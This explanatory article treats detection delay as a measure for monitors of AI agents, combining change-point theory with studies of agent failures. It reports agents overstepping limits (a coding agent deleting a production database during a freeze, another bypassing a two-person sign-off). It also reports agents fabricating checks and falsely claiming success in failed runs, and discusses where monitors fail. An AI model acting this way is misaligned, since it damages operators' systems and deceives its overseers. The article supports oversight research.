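# Detection delay as a measure of AI agent oversight

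## Error rates, false alarms and the delay before an alarm

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, opening web pages and editing files. It reads the result of each action and decides what to do next. An action and its result make up a step, and one attempt at a task is a run, which many papers call a trajectory. A run can go wrong partway through. For example, an agent might copy the wrong figure from a spreadsheet at step 12 and base its next forty steps on it. The error's onset is the moment it begins. Detection delay is the number of steps, or the time, between the onset and the alarm that alerts someone to the error.

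*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when there is reason to. It separates real-time oversight, in which a person can halt or override a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers follow aggregate behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Few people can read every step of an agent's run as it happens, so much of the watching is done by a monitor, a program that follows the agent and can raise an alarm for a human reviewer.

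Many monitors are themselves language models. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) calls the use of a language model as judge the dominant pattern, and notes that it requires a model call for every check. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such judge, AlignmentCheck, which gives a language model the original request and a record of everything the agent has done so far, and has it judge whether the newest step serves some aim other than the user's.

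Developers mostly score monitors by how often they judge correctly. They could instead measure how long an error continues before anyone is alerted. Statisticians have long used this measure, going back to the inspection of factory goods, and they can calculate quite precisely how much delay results from a given tolerance for false alarms.

### What the accuracy measures count

Recall is the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of good runs that trigger one. Precision is the share of alarms that occur in failed runs, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. All four measures need a threshold above which the monitor's score counts as an alarm. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random failed run above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

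Suppose two monitors each watch ten failed runs and ten good ones, and each catches eight of the failures and raises an alarm on one good run. Both have a recall of 0.8, a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a precision of 8/9 and an F1 of 0.84. At these rates, F1 falls to 0.57 for both if good runs outnumber failed ones ten to one. If one monitor raises its alarms 2 steps after the onset of failure and the other 20 steps after, all these measures are still the same for both, although the agent takes 18 more steps after going wrong before the second monitor raises an alarm. AUROC can also be the same for both, because it is usually computed from a single score per run, such as the highest score at any step, regardless of when that step occurred.

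Run-level scoring also counts an alarm as a success when it comes before the error. If a monitor alarms at step 5 and the agent's error begins at step 30, the monitor reacted to something other than the error, but the run still counts as a success in recall because the run failed and the monitor alarmed.

Researchers who build detectors for agents have mostly used accuracy measures. In its survey of earlier detectors, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* lists precision, recall, F1 and accuracy for TraceAegis; much the same measures, plus false-positive rates and curves, for Skynet; and AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate for LlamaFirewall, the package that contains AlignmentCheck. None of these three entries includes delay. Measuring delay can reveal differences between systems with similar accuracy. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026)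 adapted a test in which agents look for faults in system logs, such as spikes in network latency. The test had previously measured only accuracy. The new version fed the agents the logs in real time and recorded how soon they answered. Agents that could keep reading while they reasoned were about as accurate as agents that did one thing at a time, and significantly faster.

Research on video object detection faced the same problem some years earlier. Its standard score, average precision, treats each frame as a separate picture. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, pointed out that a detector which finds an object only in the second half of its time on screen gets the same score as one which finds it in every other frame. To show how little lateness affects the score, they deleted a working detector's first five detections of every object. Average precision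 fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while their measure of average delay rose from 9.0 frames to 13.8. In another comparison, a method that fully analyses only one frame in ten had a much higher average precision than an undertrained detector that processes every frame (0.613 against 0.567), but was slightly slower to detect new objects.

### Detecting a change as the data come in

*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) traces the theory to the quality control of the 1920s and 1930s. A machine makes parts within tolerance until, at some unknown moment, it starts making parts outside it. An inspector measures the parts one after another and wants to stop the line soon after that change, without frequent false alarms.

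*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem formally, starting with a sequence of observations X₁, X₂, and so on. For an agent, each observation could be a number that the monitor computes from one step. The onset of the change is at an unknown time ν, though the change may never come. Observations before ν have density f₀, and those from ν onward have density f₁. A detection rule is a stopping time τ, which means that the decision to alarm at observation n may depend only on X₁ to Xₙ. If τ comes before ν, the alarm is false. Otherwise the delay is τ − ν. (Some authors add one, so that an alarm on the first changed observation counts as a delay of 1.) In the basic version, the observations are independent and the designer knows both f₀ and f₁.

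Everything then rests on the log-likelihood ratio of an observation,

ℓ(x) = log [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ].

The log-likelihood ratio ℓ(x) is positive when the observation x is more likely under changed behaviour than under normal behaviour, and negative when it is less likely. Its average is below zero on normal data. After the onset, its average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(f₁‖f₀), which measures the average evidence for the change per observation. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. For bell-curve data with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean moves from 0 to μ, the ratio is ℓ(x) = μx − μ²/2 and the divergence is μ²/2. A shift of one standard deviation therefore gives an average of half a nat per observation, and a shift one tenth as large gives one hundredth as much.

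The oldest rule is the Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm as soon as ℓ(Xₙ) for a single observation exceeds a threshold b. Among rules with the same rate of false alarms, it has the best chance of catching the change at the moment it occurs. But it uses only the latest observation, so it is poor at detecting small shifts that show only when observations are combined.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps the memory. It adds up the log-likelihood ratios and never lets the total fall below zero:

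Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(Xₙ)), with W₀ = 0,

and it alarms when Wₙ reaches b. Without the floor at zero, a long healthy stretch would drive the total far down, and the evidence after the onset would first have to make up the deficit. The recursion has a second reading too. Wₙ equals the largest sum of evidence over all possible starting points up to now, so the rule in effect guesses the most likely onset and asks how strong the case is from there.

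In a made-up example, the mean shifts from 0 to 1 at the fourth observation, so ℓ(x) = x − 0.5. The observations are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 1.4, 0.3, 1.9 and 1.1, which give ratios of −0.3, −1.0, −0.4, 0.9, −0.2, 1.4 and 0.6. CUSUM stays at zero for the first three observations and then takes the values 0.9, 0.7, 2.1 and 2.7. With a threshold of 2, it alarms at the sixth observation, a delay of 2. A Shewhart chart with the same threshold never alarms, because no single ratio reaches 2.

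JMP, a maker of statistics software, publishes the average number of observations until an alarm for both kinds of chart, at its default settings for CUSUM:

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.57 |

In this comparison, CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and still detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times sooner. The Shewhart chart is slightly quicker for a shift of three standard deviations. Accumulating evidence from earlier steps therefore helps a great deal when an agent's errors appear as a slight drift over many steps, but not when they are abrupt and glaring.

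The Shiryaev-Roberts rule replaces CUSUM's best guess at the onset with a sum over all possible onsets. Its statistic is Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) · exp(ℓ(Xₙ)), with R₀ = 0, and it raises an alarm when Rₙ reaches a threshold A. Its false alarms are easy to bound. On healthy data the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1, so Rₙ grows by 1 per observation on average, and the average time to a false alarm is at least A observations. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky report that this rule is the best possible when the change is far in the future and the monitor restarts after each of many false alarms, a situation they compare to watching a computer network for attacks.

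### Average run length and the worst onset

Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between speed and false alarms with a simulated stream whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at sample 500, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. The shift is not visible in a plot of the raw data. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects it after 60 samples. A threshold of 1 would be faster, but it gives a false alarm at sample 112 on the same data.

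False alarms are usually measured by the average run length to false alarm, the mean number of observations before a monitor alarms when nothing has changed. ("Run" is a statistical term here and doesn't refer to an agent's run.) Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate per observation, α. The 60-sample delay comes from a single simulated sequence and was short by chance. A standard approximation that treats CUSUM's total as a continuous random walk puts the average delay for this shift and threshold near 250 samples, and the average run length to false alarm near 1,000.

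Delay is harder to define, because it depends on when the change begins. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) explains that Page measured delay only for a change present from the first observation, and that no rule with a given average run length is quickest for every onset. A rule that lowers its threshold around observation 50 will be quicker to detect errors that begin there, but it will also raise more false alarms, so it needs a higher threshold elsewhere to keep the same average run length. Statisticians therefore judge a rule by its worst-case delay, which has two definitions in current use.

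Gary Lorden's 1971 measure is the largest average delay over all possible onsets and all possible histories of observations before the onset. Moshe Pollak's 1985 measure is also the largest average delay over all possible onsets, but it averages over the histories that have not already set off an alarm. Lorden's figure can never be smaller than Pollak's, because it uses the worst history instead of an average. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky call Lorden's measure overly pessimistic and prefer Pollak's for practical work. The two measures are equal for CUSUM. Its average delay is longest when its total is zero at the onset, and the total also starts at zero, so both measures equal the average delay for a change at the first observation. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. The optimal rule under Pollak's measure is known only in special cases.

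A Bayesian version replaces the worst case with a prior distribution over the onset time. In Albert Shiryaev's formulation, the chance that the change arrives at the next observation, if it has not arrived yet, is constant. The monitor updates the probability that the change has already happened and raises an alarm when this probability crosses a threshold. Among all rules with the same probability of a false alarm, this one has the smallest average delay. It suits a user who has some idea of how often agents go wrong. As the constant chance approaches zero, Shiryaev's rule becomes the Shiryaev-Roberts rule.

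### How small the delay can get

For a monitor with false-alarm rate α, the theory gives a lower bound on the worst average delay, by either definition:

delay ≥ |log α| / D(f₁‖f₀), as α goes to 0.

Lorden proved the bound for his measure of delay, and Tze Leung Lai proved it for Pollak's. CUSUM with its threshold set to |log α| reaches the bound as α approaches zero. The bound's numerator is the amount of evidence needed to keep false alarms within the limit, and its denominator is the rate at which evidence arrives.

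The reason has to do with what a change can do to the odds of an alarm. Take a rule that gives one false alarm per 1/α healthy observations on average. Somewhere in the sequence there must be a stretch of d observations in which the rule, fed healthy data and silent up to then, alarms with a probability of at most about d·α. If every stretch had a higher chance than that, false alarms would come sooner than they do. Now place the onset at the start of this stretch. The rule itself does not change, and the same sequences of data set it off as before. Only their probabilities are different, and for any one sequence the new probability is the old one times the exponential of the summed log-likelihood ratios. After d changed observations that sum is close to d·D. The change can therefore multiply the chance of an alarm by roughly exp(d·D) and hardly more, and to lift it from d·α to nearly 1 takes

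d ≈ (|log α| − log d) / D.

As α shrinks, log d becomes negligible beside |log α|, and the bound is what remains.

*High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) uses the same change of probabilities in a short proof for a related problem, but divides by the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio after the change instead of the divergence. For a one-sigma shift, this logarithm is twice the divergence, so the bound is weaker. In the paper's simulations, the delays of an actual detector are well above the bound.

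The theorem's formula, |log α|/D, applies as α goes to 0, and at practical settings it can overstate the delay. JMP's CUSUM chart, with an average run length of 465, finds a one-sigma shift after 10.4 observations, while the formula gives 12.3. The gap is much wider for the survey's tiny shift, where D = 0.005. With a run length near 1,000, the formula gives about 1,400 samples, but CUSUM needs about 250. Neither case contradicts the theorem, because the log d term that the formula omits is not negligible at these settings. Including it lowers the 1,400 to about 280. Anyone who treats the short formula's result as a hard floor for an agent monitor will be misled, most of all when the signal is weak.

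The slope is more reliable. Xie and colleagues plot CUSUM's delay against the logarithm of the run length for a shift of 0.75 standard deviations and find a line with a slope of about 1/D, or 3.6 observations per nat. Reducing false alarms tenfold therefore adds about eight observations to the delay, compared with around 460 for the shift of 0.1. A better signal, one with a larger D, shortens the delay in proportion, which adjusting the threshold cannot do.

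These formulas assume that steps are independent and that f₁ is known in advance. Neither assumption holds for agents, because each step follows from the last and errors take many forms. Lai showed in 1998 that CUSUM still reaches the bound for dependent observations if the likelihood ratios take the past into account and the average evidence per observation converges to a constant, which then replaces D. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests the same approach for monitoring deployed language models. When f₁ is unknown, the designer can use the best-fitting alternative at each step or average over many alternatives. Both methods usually lose the simple recursion and so need more computation. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe versions that reduce the computation by looking back over only a limited window.

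### False alarms per step and per run

A false-alarm budget is the highest rate of alarms on healthy behaviour that the user will accept. It is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the rate is per step or per run. If a monitor alarms on 1% of healthy steps, a healthy run of 120 independent steps has a 0.99^120, or about 30%, chance of finishing without an alarm. The monitor therefore interrupts about 70% of healthy runs. To interrupt only 1% of them, it can alarm on no more than about 0.008% of steps, or one in 12,000.

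The steps of a real run are not independent. If false alarms cluster in the same few runs, fewer than 70% of runs will have one. The stricter limit is still safe, because the chance of at least one false alarm in a run cannot exceed the sum of the chances at its steps.

The stricter limit reduces false alarms by a larger factor than it lengthens the delay. Going from 1% per step to 1% per run raises |log α| from 4.6 to 9.4, so the monitor needs roughly twice the evidence before raising an alarm. With half a nat of evidence per step, the delay given by the short formula rises from 9 steps to 19. Two monitors with a stated false alarm rate of 1% may differ by a factor of two in delay simply because one rate is per step and the other is per run.

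With a fixed threshold, a false alarm also becomes more likely the longer an agent works. Huang and Veeravalli note that for CUSUM, the probability of a false alarm at some point goes to 1 as the horizon grows, whatever the threshold. They propose a threshold that rises with the logarithm of time, which can limit this probability to 1% over a run of any length. With the setting they use in their experiments, that threshold starts at 5.1 nats and reaches 14.7 by step 120, so errors that begin late take longer to catch. If the agent has a hard cap of 120 steps, a constant threshold of log(120/0.01), or 9.4 nats, is enough to keep the chance of a false alarm below 1% over the whole run.

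Average run length can mislead here as well. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky argue that it is an adequate summary only if the waiting time to a false alarm is roughly geometric, with the same small chance of an alarm at every observation. This holds for independent data and the common detection rules, but may not hold in general. A monitor that alarms at the first step half the time when nothing is wrong, and otherwise at step 1,999, has an average run length of 1,000. It would interrupt half of all healthy 50-step runs, while a monitor with geometric waiting times and the same average would interrupt 5%. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky suggest instead limiting the maximum probability of a false alarm within any window of a given length. For agents, whose runs are short by the standards of this theory, the share of healthy runs interrupted is a similar measure and is easy to count.

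Comparisons of delay need a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a monitor that alarmed at every step would score best. Mao and colleagues show that setting this limit by comparing detectors at equal precision can be misleading. In their example, a detector becomes more confident about an object in the last of four frames. This improves its precision, which allows a lower threshold, and its measured delay falls from 2 frames to 0 even though its early detections are no better than before. They instead fix the number of false alarms relative to the number of real objects, which later successes cannot affect.

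### Errors that no alarm catches

Measuring delay only on caught errors favors monitors that miss the hard cases. The two monitors with equal recall had delays of 2 and 20 steps, but these figures cover only the eight failures in ten that each one caught. If every failed run continues for 30 steps after the onset, and each missed error counts as a 30-step delay, the averages become 7.6 and 22 steps. A third monitor that alarms 1 step after the onset but catches only three failures in ten would be the fastest of the three on caught errors. With misses counted, its average would be 21.3 steps, only slightly better than that of the slower monitor.

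Mao and colleagues cap the delay at 30 frames, and count an object the detector never finds as a delay of 30. The cap is simple, but someone has to choose its value. It also assumes that the recording continues for at least that long. Agent runs end at varying points after an error begins. If a run stops three steps after the error begins without an alarm, we know only that the delay would have been more than three steps.

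When a run ends without an alarm, its detection delay is unknown, just as survival time is unknown for a patient who leaves a medical study alive. In *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026) use the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical statisticians use for such patients. For example, among five failed runs, three might get alarms 2, 4 and 9 steps after the error begins, while the other two end without an alarm after 3 and 10 steps. The average delay among the three detected errors is 5 steps. Kaplan-Meier instead estimates the share of errors still undetected at each delay. At step 2, one of the five runs gets an alarm, so the share falls to 0.8. The run that ends at step 3 is then removed from the count without being treated as detected. At step 4, one of the three remaining runs gets an alarm, so the share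 falls by a third, to 0.53. At step 9, one of the last two runs gets an alarm, so the share halves to 0.27. The area under the curve of these shares up to step 10 is the estimated average delay, 6.5 steps.

Miyagawa and Ebihara prove that cutting sequences short biases the usual average delay downward, and that their survival estimate is no more biased, and usually less. They also compared six detectors on 51,326 smartphone recordings of people's movements, ranging from 1 to 54,401 observations in length. At high thresholds, few recordings triggered an alarm, and the usual averages became erratic because they used only those few. The survival estimates were steadier because they use every recording with a change, except those where the alarm came too early.

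The method requires that the point at which a sequence ends be independent of when the alarm would have come, and agents may well break this condition. An agent's error can end the run, for instance by causing a crash or leading the agent to submit a confident wrong answer early. The two researchers warn that the bias increases sharply if runs tend to end just before the monitor would have alarmed. Also, no estimator can recover delays longer than the longest run in the data.

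For some uses, average delay is the wrong summary. If a payment goes out eight steps after the agent picks the wrong account, an alarm at step 9 is no more useful than one at step 90. In *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, Tajer and Heydari (2026) score a rule by the probability that it alarms within a fixed window after the change, while keeping the average run length to false alarm above a set value. This score counts a miss and a late alarm the same, so a long delay cannot dominate it. The Shewhart chart is the best rule when the window is a single observation. For longer windows, they show that another rule with a constant threshold is optimal in the limit, as long as the window grows faster than the lower bound on delay, which is the logarithm of the required run length divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Their theory also covers changes that come and go several times,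 with unknown beginnings and durations, as happens when an agent makes a mistake, corrects it and later makes another.

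## How errors enter and persist in agent runs

Change detection assumes that behaviour shifts once and stays shifted until someone reacts to an alarm, as with a worn machine tool. Agents often do not behave this way, and the delay formulas are informative only for errors that roughly fit this pattern.

Errors in agents' work follow three main patterns. An error may be a single action that is over at once, such as deleting a database. An agent may build later steps on an earlier error, such as a wrong figure copied from a spreadsheet. Or the error rate may rise across many runs and stay high, for example after a provider changes the underlying model.

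### One wrong action, a kept error, a higher error rate

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it afterwards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed this and 694 other documented failures between people and deployed AI systems in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). In another of these failures, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. An alarm one step after such an action can speed up the repair but cannot prevent the damage.

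*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs on programming, terminal and science tasks. The tasks required none of these actions, and 75% of them were irreversible. A simple keyword scan missed 77% of the 65. To be useful, a check on an irreversible action must come before the agent executes it, and recall and false alarms describe such a check well enough.

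An agent can also build on an error without noticing it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything. The agent carried on as if the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository. The error had lasted for 21 steps, most of which looked normal.

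When the error rate rises, the natural unit to observe is a whole run. If an update raises the share of failed runs from 10% to 20%, the share stays at 20% until someone fixes the cause, much as in the factory. Each run provides little evidence, about 0.044 nats in this example, so a detector needs dozens of runs to detect the change.

### What follows a wrong step

Rahman and colleagues had people check the steps of the programming and terminal runs. A step counted as wrong if the agent's decision was mistaken given the evidence it had at the time and led away from any path to a solution. In programming, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

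This looks like a temporary change from f₀ to f₁. The same percentages imply that wrong steps come in stretches averaging only 1.7 steps in programming and 2.4 in terminal work. The agent then takes a step that is reasonable in itself but often builds on the earlier mistake. In 84.1% of failed runs, the annotators had labelled the last step correct. A CUSUM that tracked only whether each step was correct would rise briefly and then fall back towards zero, even though the task was already lost. To catch an error that persists, a monitor has to compare later steps with the original request or the real state of the files.

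Part of the jump in error rates may come from the tasks, since a hard task produces more wrong steps throughout. There is also some evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model's later accuracy fell when researchers inserted wrong outputs into its history.

Many errors do no lasting harm. Rahman and colleagues found that 30.5% of runs in which they could locate a first mistake still ended with the task solved. The share was 72% in programming, where failing tests and error messages expose mistakes, and 19% in terminal work. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. An alarm on one of these errors correctly identifies a bad step, but it counts as a false alarm when scoring is done by run.

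Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, where the failure built up gradually. Any detection delay reported for such a run depends on which point someone chose as the start of the failure.

### Where errors entered in 95 failed runs

The November 2026 study by Wang, Wen and colleagues is the most detailed attempt so far to trace errors from origin to symptom. The researchers used published logs of 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents share a task. Of these, 88 come from Who&When, a collection of failures on questions that mostly require web research. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs specialised agents, produced 29 of the 88, and CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team for each question, produced 59. The other seven runs come from a collection that covers mostly programming systems.

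Claude, a language model, read each log in full and completed a 38-field record under a written protocol that required it to cite a place in the log for every step it named. The researchers have no second set of human annotations to compare with these records, but they compared the origins Claude identified with the "decisive" steps that people had already marked in Who&When. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs. Claude's origin was earlier in 37 of the 88 runs, by a median of 3 steps, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption behind the decisive step. It was later in 11 runs. A monitor's measured delay would therefore often differ by several steps depending on which definition of onset the evaluator used.

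In the Who&When runs, errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through. The symptom, meaning the wrong final output or the end of the run, appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, with a mean of 17.9 and a maximum of 126. The median gap was 18 steps in Magentic-One's long runs and 5 in CaptainAgent's short ones.

Of the failures, 42% began with a wrong decision made despite adequate information. Another 26% began with a fabrication, such as an agent reporting a check it had never performed or passing a placeholder to a tool as if it were a real key, and 11% began with a misread or ignored observation. In 13 runs the error was there from the start, mostly because CaptainAgent's manager had given its team a garbled or substituted task. A monitor that learns what is normal from a run's opening steps would treat such an error as normal.

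The protocol also has seven "dynamics", ways in which an error persists or spreads. One run can show several.

| Dynamic | Meaning | Runs (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | An agent keeps a wrong belief or other wrong state and reuses it | 74 |
| Observability debt | Finding the cause requires links that are missing from view | 44 |
| Repeated exposure | More steps give an error more chances to occur | 38 |
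| Drift | The run moves away from a stated goal, plan or policy | 36 |
| Cascade | One error affects several later events | 23 |
| Resource exhaustion | The work or the repair exceeds its budget | 18 |
| External impact | Consequences remain after a restore of the agent's own state | 0 |

Contamination, another term for the kept error, is by far the most common dynamic. The zero for external impact reflects the choice of tasks, since almost no run touched a system outside its sandbox. We therefore cannot use this sample to estimate how often agents do something like deleting a live database.

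In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared. Agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged. An agent, tool or checker flagged some deviation in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the wrong state. Typically the orchestrator noticed a loop and changed the next action, but kept the belief that had caused the loop. Earlier alarms would have achieved little in these runs without a better response.

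For each run, the annotating model also judged which controls would have both detected the error and had access to the affected state, and which of these was the most direct.

| Control | Runs reached | Most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge reading the evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Task and limits fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
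| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Rules enforced on actions | 30 | 3 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Coordination rules between agents | 18 | 4 |
| Separating data from instructions | 4 | 1 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 | 0 |

Requiring a source for every stored fact was most often the direct remedy, mainly for fabrications. A checkpoint alone would remedy almost no errors because it does not detect them. If something else had detected the error, restoring the agent's state to just before the error's origin would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the agent would have repeated the error because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule. These are judgments made from logs, and nobody has rerun the agents with the controls in place.

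The researchers also found a fault outside the agents. In the full Who&When collection, a model provider's content filter cut off the orchestrator in 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A fault that affects so many runs in the same way is easier to see in statistics across runs than in the steps of any single run.

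### A constant chance of error

The simplest model of when errors begin gives every step the same chance p of an error, so the share of runs still error-free after N steps is (1 − p)^N. With p at 1%, 61% of runs are error-free after 50 steps and 37% after 100. The share falls below half at step 69. Shiryaev's Bayesian detection rule uses the same assumption about when the change it is meant to detect occurs.

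Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need for the task. He used data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long tasks take people and how often agents complete them. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes and an 80% length of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A natural interpretation of the model is that a task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

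In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis had fitted Weibull curves, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), to METR's data. The hazard, meaning the chance of failing next given success so far, is constant if k = 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Estimates of k for agents clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. When k is 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24% each time the elapsed task time doubles.

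But Ord had already noted in a footnote to the 2025 paper that mixing easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Suppose half the tasks have a 0.2% chance of error per step and the other half 5%. The average chance of error is 2.6% at the first step. After 50 steps, most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average is down to 0.6%, although the chance of error per step has not changed on any task.

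Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that in a standard model of varying task difficulty, a Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases. If the hazard is constant, two runs of one task both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on a task twice as long. If it rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long. Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's repeated runs. In the main analysis of the newer data, 9 of 10 leading models showed a rising hazard, but none of the ten did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

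Even the repeated runs support such a reading only if the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, an open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when it had 48. A second model showed a larger gap. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. These models were doing arithmetic, not acting as agents, but the result suggests that a monitor's calibration on short runs may not hold on long ones.

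The early onsets are also hard to reconcile with a constant hazard. If runs had equal length and half of all errors fell in the first 18%, a constant hazard would leave only about one run in forty free of errors. However, failed runs often last longer because the agent attempts repairs, which makes the onset look earlier as a share of the run. It is unclear from the data whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. A constant hazard remains a reasonable starting assumption, but not for predicting exactly when errors occur.

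It also leaves out recovery. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. Without recovery, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If each error also has a 5% chance per step of being found and fixed, which would take 20 steps on average if failure didn't end the wait first, survival rises to about 31%. At 25% per step, or 4 steps on average, it is about 64%. The numbers are invented, but they show how much a shorter delay can improve survival when an alarm leads to a real repair.

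### How many steps are left

Many failed runs end before a monitor can gather much evidence. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports figures for AFTraj-2K, a public collection of agent runs with labelled failure onsets. Of its 771 failed runs with at least four steps, 61% end within three steps of the onset, and only 53 (6.9%) have nine or more steps left after it.

The 9-step delay calculated earlier, for half a nat per step and 1% false alarms per step, is longer than what remains of most of these runs. To alarm within three steps, a monitor would need up to about 1.5 nats per step, which for bell-curve data means a shift of 1.75 standard deviations. In most AFTraj-2K failures, an alarm has to come from one or two glaring steps if it comes at all, and the average delay in steps adds little information beyond whether the monitor caught the error.

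Coding agents working in a terminal leave more time to catch an error. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs with a median length of 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7. The median point after which the agent never recovered was about step 12, and the median first visible sign of trouble was at about step 16. A monitor that waits for visible signs therefore starts roughly nine steps late, however quickly it reacts. In the theory's terms, the observations do not change when the error occurs, and D is close to zero until a visible sign appears.

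The time for a rescue can be much shorter than these medians suggest. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step. The gap was zero in 39% of runs and more than ten steps in 20%. When the researchers had a language model read partial runs and judge whether that point had passed, its median lead time was zero. However, "no recovery" means only that the agent did not recover on its own. A reviewer who can correct the plan or restore files may still save the run after that point.

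### Failed runs that end in a claim of success

An agent can also end a failed run by announcing that it has finished the job. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and measured it in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, where a program checks the final state of the database. Of the 1,730 failures, 36% ended in a false claim. The rate depended heavily on the setting:

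| Setting | Failed runs | Ended in a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 393 | 45% |
| Retail service | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom service | 442 | 3% |
| Coding agents in personal apps (AppWorld) | 1,879 | 75.8% |

The rate may be low in the telecom setting because the simulated customer could check the state independently, but Advani studied only one such setting. The AppWorld figure covers only failed runs in which the agent explicitly reported success or failure, and it excludes agent designs that always reported success. The rate ranged from 13% to 79% across the customer-service models. Advani sorted the customer-service failures by the wording of the closing message, and people who checked 200 of them agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

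Language models used as judges did poorly on these runs. None of the five judges exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 in customer service with any of the prompts tried, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as proof that the task was complete. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

Delay measured from the false claim itself is nearly meaningless, because the claim usually ends the run. But the error often starts earlier. On random splits of the data, Advani's classifier scored 0.924 without the closing message and 0.934 with only that message, so the earlier text holds much of the signal. Because the classifier read whole runs, we do not know how early it could have raised an alarm. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26% of their failed runs, and the median fabrication started exactly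 at the point of no recovery. Even a monitor that spots the fabrication at once will often be too late for the agent to recover unaided.

### Where delay is worth measuring

Detection delay is a meaningful measure for a persistent error if evaluators can agree on when the error began, the run continues long enough for an alarm, and someone can still correct the underlying belief or plan. Magentic-One's runs and many terminal coding runs leave enough steps for an alarm and a correction. Most failures in AFTraj-2K do not, so the share of errors caught before the run ends is more informative for them. For irreversible actions, the right measure is the share of errors caught before the agent acts.

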